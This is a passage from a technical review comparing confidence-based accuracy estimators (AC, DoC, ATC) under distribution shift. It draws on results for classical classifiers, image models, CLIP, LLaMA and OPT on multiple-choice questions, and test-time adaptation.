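For LightGBM, which combines many small decision trees, AC's error was only about what chance alone would produce in batches of 500. AC also beat ATC in most other cases, whereas Garg and colleagues found the opposite for neural networks on images and text. ATC did best for the random forest on the first dataset. It did badly for nearest neighbours even without a shift, probably because that classifier's confidence is the share of votes among a few neighbours, so it takes only a few values and no threshold fits well.

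AC failed for the two simplest classifiers on the circular data. One was logistic regression, which can only draw a straight boundary. Before calibration, its AC error grew by almost exactly as much as its accuracy fell, so its average confidence must have stayed near 80% while its accuracy dropped to 52%. Calibrating it on source data reduced its calibration error on that data to 0.1%, but AC was still about 27 points too high under the strongest shift. AC can therefore be inaccurate even when the shift is a pure covariate shift and the classifier is well calibrated on the source.

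Naive Bayes's calibration errors largely cancelled in one experiment on the circular data. Before calibration and without shift, its calibration error was 21.4%, but AC was off by only 2.1 percentage points. With the first increase in hard points, AC's error rose to 14.7 percentage points.

After calibration, the correlation between AC's error and the calibration error across all classifiers and shifts was 0.98 for the straight boundary and 0.99 for the circular one. For ATC, the correlations were 0.26 and 0.61. A high correlation is expected for AC because the calibration error limits how far off AC can be. Still, Kivimäki and colleagues sensibly conclude that studies of these estimators should report calibration errors so that readers can compare their results.

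The comparison of AC with DoC is less reliable, because the calculation probably contains a mistake. After calibration the two nearly agree, as they should. Before calibration, DoC appears much worse than AC for naive Bayes on the first dataset, with an error of 8.5 points against 3.9 when there is no shift. Without a shift, the source and target gaps are equal except for chance differences, so unfitted DoC should be off by only about one point.

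### Underconfident classifiers

AC underestimates accuracy whenever the classifier is underconfident on the target data. One common cause is label smoothing, a training method that takes a little probability from the correct class and spreads it over all classes. With three classes and 10% smoothing, the training label gives the correct class a probability of 0.933 instead of 1. A network that learned this perfectly would be right every time with a confidence of 0.933.

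*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* gives some of the clearest evidence on the direction of the bias, because it reports the best temperature for each model on each dataset. This temperature is above 1 if the model is overconfident on that dataset and below 1 if it is underconfident. Most models were slightly overconfident on ordinary ImageNet images and became more so on stronger corruptions. The exception, EfficientNet-NoisyStudent, was strongly underconfident, and it was the only family in the study trained with label smoothing. Corruption could improve its calibration, because the usual shift toward overconfidence offset its initial underconfidence.

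AC can therefore be too low on a mild shift and too high on a strong one. These figures are invented:

| | Accuracy | AC | Error of AC | Unfitted DoC estimate | Error of unfitted DoC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 0.95 | 0.87 | −0.08 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Mild shift | 0.90 | 0.85 | −0.05 | 0.93 | +0.03 |
| Moderate shift | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.88 | +0.08 |
| Strong shift | 0.70 | 0.78 | +0.08 | 0.86 | +0.16 |

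AC equals the true accuracy under the moderate shift, but only by coincidence. Unfitted DoC is too high on every target because subtracting a negative source gap raises the estimate. An underconfident classifier can therefore reverse AC's bias and make DoC's worse.

One could train with just enough label smoothing to make AC match accuracy on the expected target, but this requires knowing how strong the shift will be. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* tested different amounts of smoothing on one network and found that the best amount depended on the severity of the corruption. After temperature scaling, the version trained without smoothing was the best calibrated at every severity.

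Too high a temperature has a similar effect. With two classes, a very high temperature brings every confidence close to 0.5, so if the classifier is right on 70% of target images, AC is about 20 points too low. Average confidence on the source also approaches 0.5, so DoC approaches zero and the unfitted estimate approaches the source accuracy, which is too high if accuracy has fallen.

Ensembles can be underconfident too. If two networks give pneumonia probabilities of 0.8 and 0.4, their confidences are 0.8 and 0.6, with a mean of 0.7. The ensemble averages the two probabilities to get 0.6, so its confidence is 0.6. An ensemble's average confidence never exceeds the mean of its members' average confidences, by the same inequality that explains how noise raises confidence. If each member's average confidence equals its accuracy, and the ensemble is more accurate than its average member, AC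 underestimates the ensemble's accuracy.

Mixup, which trains a network on blends of two images with blended labels, should also tend to lower confidence. The main benchmarks report errors without their signs, so it is unclear how often any of this makes AC too low in practice.

### Overconfident twice, but DoC is too low

Unfitted DoC underestimates accuracy when confidence falls more than accuracy, which can happen even if the classifier is overconfident on both datasets. Suppose a two-class classifier's logits differ by 4 on every image from the first hospital, which gives a confidence of 0.982, and the classifier is right on 85% of the images. The new hospital's scanner produces fainter images, which halves the difference between the logits but doesn't change any prediction. Confidence falls to 0.881, while accuracy stays at 85%.

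The classifier is overconfident by 13.2 points at the first hospital and 3.1 points at the new one, so AC's estimate for the new hospital is 3.1 points too high. Unfitted DoC treats the whole drop in confidence as a drop in accuracy and estimates 74.9%, which is 10.1 points too low. Using a line with a slope of 1.5, fitted on harsher shifts, would make the DoC estimate 15.2 points too low.

Unfitted DoC does worse than AC here only because the source gap is more than twice the target gap. Kivimäki and colleagues write that it must do worse whenever the gap shrinks, but a shrinking gap is not enough by itself.

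Real DoC estimates are probably too low on occasion, as a few seem to have been on Garg and colleagues' natural ImageNet targets.

### Newer image models

*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) covers 180 models from 16 families, including some of the first vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. The vision transformers and MLP-Mixer, which also lacks convolutions, were better calibrated than older networks of similar accuracy, and their calibration deteriorated more slowly as corruptions became stronger. Within most families, larger models stayed better calibrated under strong corruption than smaller ones.

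More training data didn't explain the difference. One ResNet's ECE after temperature scaling was 1.85%, 1.82% and 1.85% when it was pretrained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images, respectively. The paper suggests that the network's architecture matters more.

AC should therefore be more accurate for the better-calibrated families. But most models still became more overconfident as the shift grew, so the bias shrank but kept the same sign.

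*Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) tested both estimators on fine-tuned foundation models (large models already trained on broad data). It reports relative errors, so a 10% error for a model that is right half the time means 5 percentage points.

| Target | AC | Unfitted DoC | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 11.5% | 11.9% | 6.9% |
| CIFAR-10.1, a new test set | 4.9% | 5.4% | 2.6% |
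| CIFAR-100-C | 17.6% | 15.0% | 8.2% |
| ImageNet-C | 22.8% | 13.4% | 15.9% |

On ImageNet-C, DoC had the smallest error of the six methods compared, including the paper's own. On the two CIFAR-10 targets, it did slightly worse than AC, perhaps because some models were underconfident on source data. The corruption results exclude corruptions on which the main assumption of the paper's own method failed.

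Evidence on vision-language models is thinner. The best known is CLIP, which learned to match images with captions and can classify a photograph by comparing it with the class names. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* found CLIP well calibrated for its accuracy without training on ImageNet labels. But Lv, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Shift-Aware Calibration for Fine-Tuned CLIP*, report that prompt tuning, which adjusts the text representing each class, can widen the gap between confidence and accuracy, particularly on classes not used in the tuning. They correct each confidence according to how far the tuned model's logits differ from the original's.

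*Dynamic Distribution-Aware Uncertainty Tracking in Vision-Language Representation Learning* (2026) reports that on shifted images, CLIP's accuracy can hold steady or even rise while ViLU, a separate method for estimating CLIP's uncertainty, becomes much less reliable. On the cartoons and paintings of ImageNet-Rendition, ViLU has trouble distinguishing an unusual style from unfamiliar content. If CLIP's own confidence fell on such images while its accuracy held, unfitted DoC would underestimate its accuracy. Neither paper on CLIP gives errors for AC or DoC, so this is a guess.

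### Language models answering multiple-choice questions

In *Estimating Large Language Model Capabilities without Labeled Test Data*, Fu, Ye and colleagues (2023) tested AC on two LLaMA and two OPT language models. Each prompt contained three to five solved examples followed by a new question. They defined confidence as the probability of the chosen answer divided by the total probability of all answer options.

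One set of questions, MMLU, covers many school and professional subjects with four options per question. The table gives the mean absolute errors over subjects. "Mean of other subjects" is a simple guess that uses the model's average accuracy on labeled subjects instead of confidence.

| Model | Average accuracy | AC | AC after scaling | Mean of other subjects | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 31.1% | 5.5 | 5.6 | 5.3 | 20.3 |
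| LLaMA-13B | 45.5% | 5.1 | 14.1 | 9.9 | 20.5 |
| OPT-6.7B | 26.7% | 8.4 | 3.9 | 3.5 | 24.5 |
| OPT-13B | 26.8% | 6.2 | 4.4 | 4.3 | 24.7 |

Only the LLaMA-13B results are interesting, because the other models were right little more often than the 25% expected from answering at random. For LLaMA-13B, AC had about half the error of the simple guess and was more accurate than an estimate from 32 labelled questions per subject. On a second, more varied collection of multiple-choice tasks, AC's errors ranged from 6.9 to 13.4 points.

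Fu and colleagues chose the temperature so that average confidence matched accuracy on other tasks. This reduced the error for both OPT models but nearly tripled it for LLaMA-13B, so a temperature that suits one set of tasks can be wrong for another.

The errors are reported without signs, but the number of options helps show their direction. With four options, AC can't fall below 25%. OPT-6.7B's accuracy was close to 25% on most subjects, so AC couldn't have been much too low on those. The model's average error of 8.4 points must therefore consist mostly of overestimates. The same argument doesn't show the direction of the errors for LLaMA-13B.

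These results are a weak guide to the language models of 2026. Fu and colleagues tested no model with more than 13 billion parameters and none trained to follow instructions, and they note that such training may seriously damage calibration. They didn't test DoC. They also couldn't apply AC to questions with free-form answers, because they scored those answers by word overlap but measured confidence by the log-probability of the whole answer, and the two are on different scales.

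### Models that adapt to the target

Test-time adaptation uses unlabelled target inputs to change a trained model while it is in use. The simplest method in *Test-Time Adaptation Induces Stronger Accuracy and Agreement-on-the-Line* (Kim, Sun and colleagues, 2023) is BN_Adapt. Many networks rescale their activations using averages stored during training, and BN_Adapt replaces these with averages from the target. TENT and ETA also adjust some of the network's parameters to make its predictions less spread out over the classes, and so more confident.

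The table shows the effect on both estimators, averaged over many networks. iWildCam consists of wildlife photographs from automatic cameras, and the target photographs come from new camera locations.

| Target | Adaptation | True error rate | Error of AC | Error of unfitted DoC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | None | 31.4% | 17.4 | 15.0 |
| CIFAR-10-C | TENT | 15.4% | 7.7 | 4.7 |
| ImageNet-C | None | 80.4% | 17.3 | 13.7 |
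| ImageNet-C | BN_Adapt | 69.1% | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| ImageNet-C | TENT | 56.6% | 12.7 | 6.5 |
| ImageNet-C | ETA | 56.6% | 34.4 | 7.9 |
| Camelyon17 | None | 34.1% | 21.7 | 17.3 |
| Camelyon17 | TENT | 14.4% | 6.9 | 3.4 |
| iWildCam | None | 50.3% | 23.9 | 2.7 |
| iWildCam | TENT | 47.4% | 28.0 | 3.2 |
| iWildCam | ETA | 46.5% | 29.3 | 3.4 |

The bias can be small even when accuracy drops a lot. With BN_Adapt, the errors of both estimators on ImageNet-C fell almost to zero, although the networks still misclassified more than two thirds of the images.

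TENT made the networks more accurate than BN_Adapt did, but AC's error was four times as large with TENT. If the AC estimates were too high in both cases, average confidence must have been about 22 points higher with TENT, while accuracy was only 12 points higher. This is expected because TENT adjusts a model to be more confident, and AC estimates accuracy from that confidence.

DoC was affected much less. Kim and colleagues also let the networks adapt while processing source data, so the source gap presumably included most of the added overconfidence. With ETA on ImageNet-C, AC's and DoC's errors differ by 26.5 points, so the source gap must have averaged at least that much.

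Even without adaptation, unfitted DoC was off by less than 3 points on iWildCam, the smallest error of the six estimators, while AC was off by almost 24. Unfitted DoC assumes that a network is miscalibrated by the same amount on the source and the target, and these networks must have been badly miscalibrated by nearly the same amount on both.

An analyst who uses DoC with an adapting model should therefore measure source confidence after the model has adapted to source data in the same way. Suppose the X-ray classifier is right on 80% of images at the first hospital, and adaptation raises its average confidence there from 0.85 to 0.95 without changing its accuracy. At the new hospital, its average confidence after adaptation is 0.85. This is 10 points below the adapted source confidence, so unfitted DoC estimates an accuracy of 70%. If the analyst used the source confidence from before adaptation,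 the difference would be zero and the estimate would be 80%.
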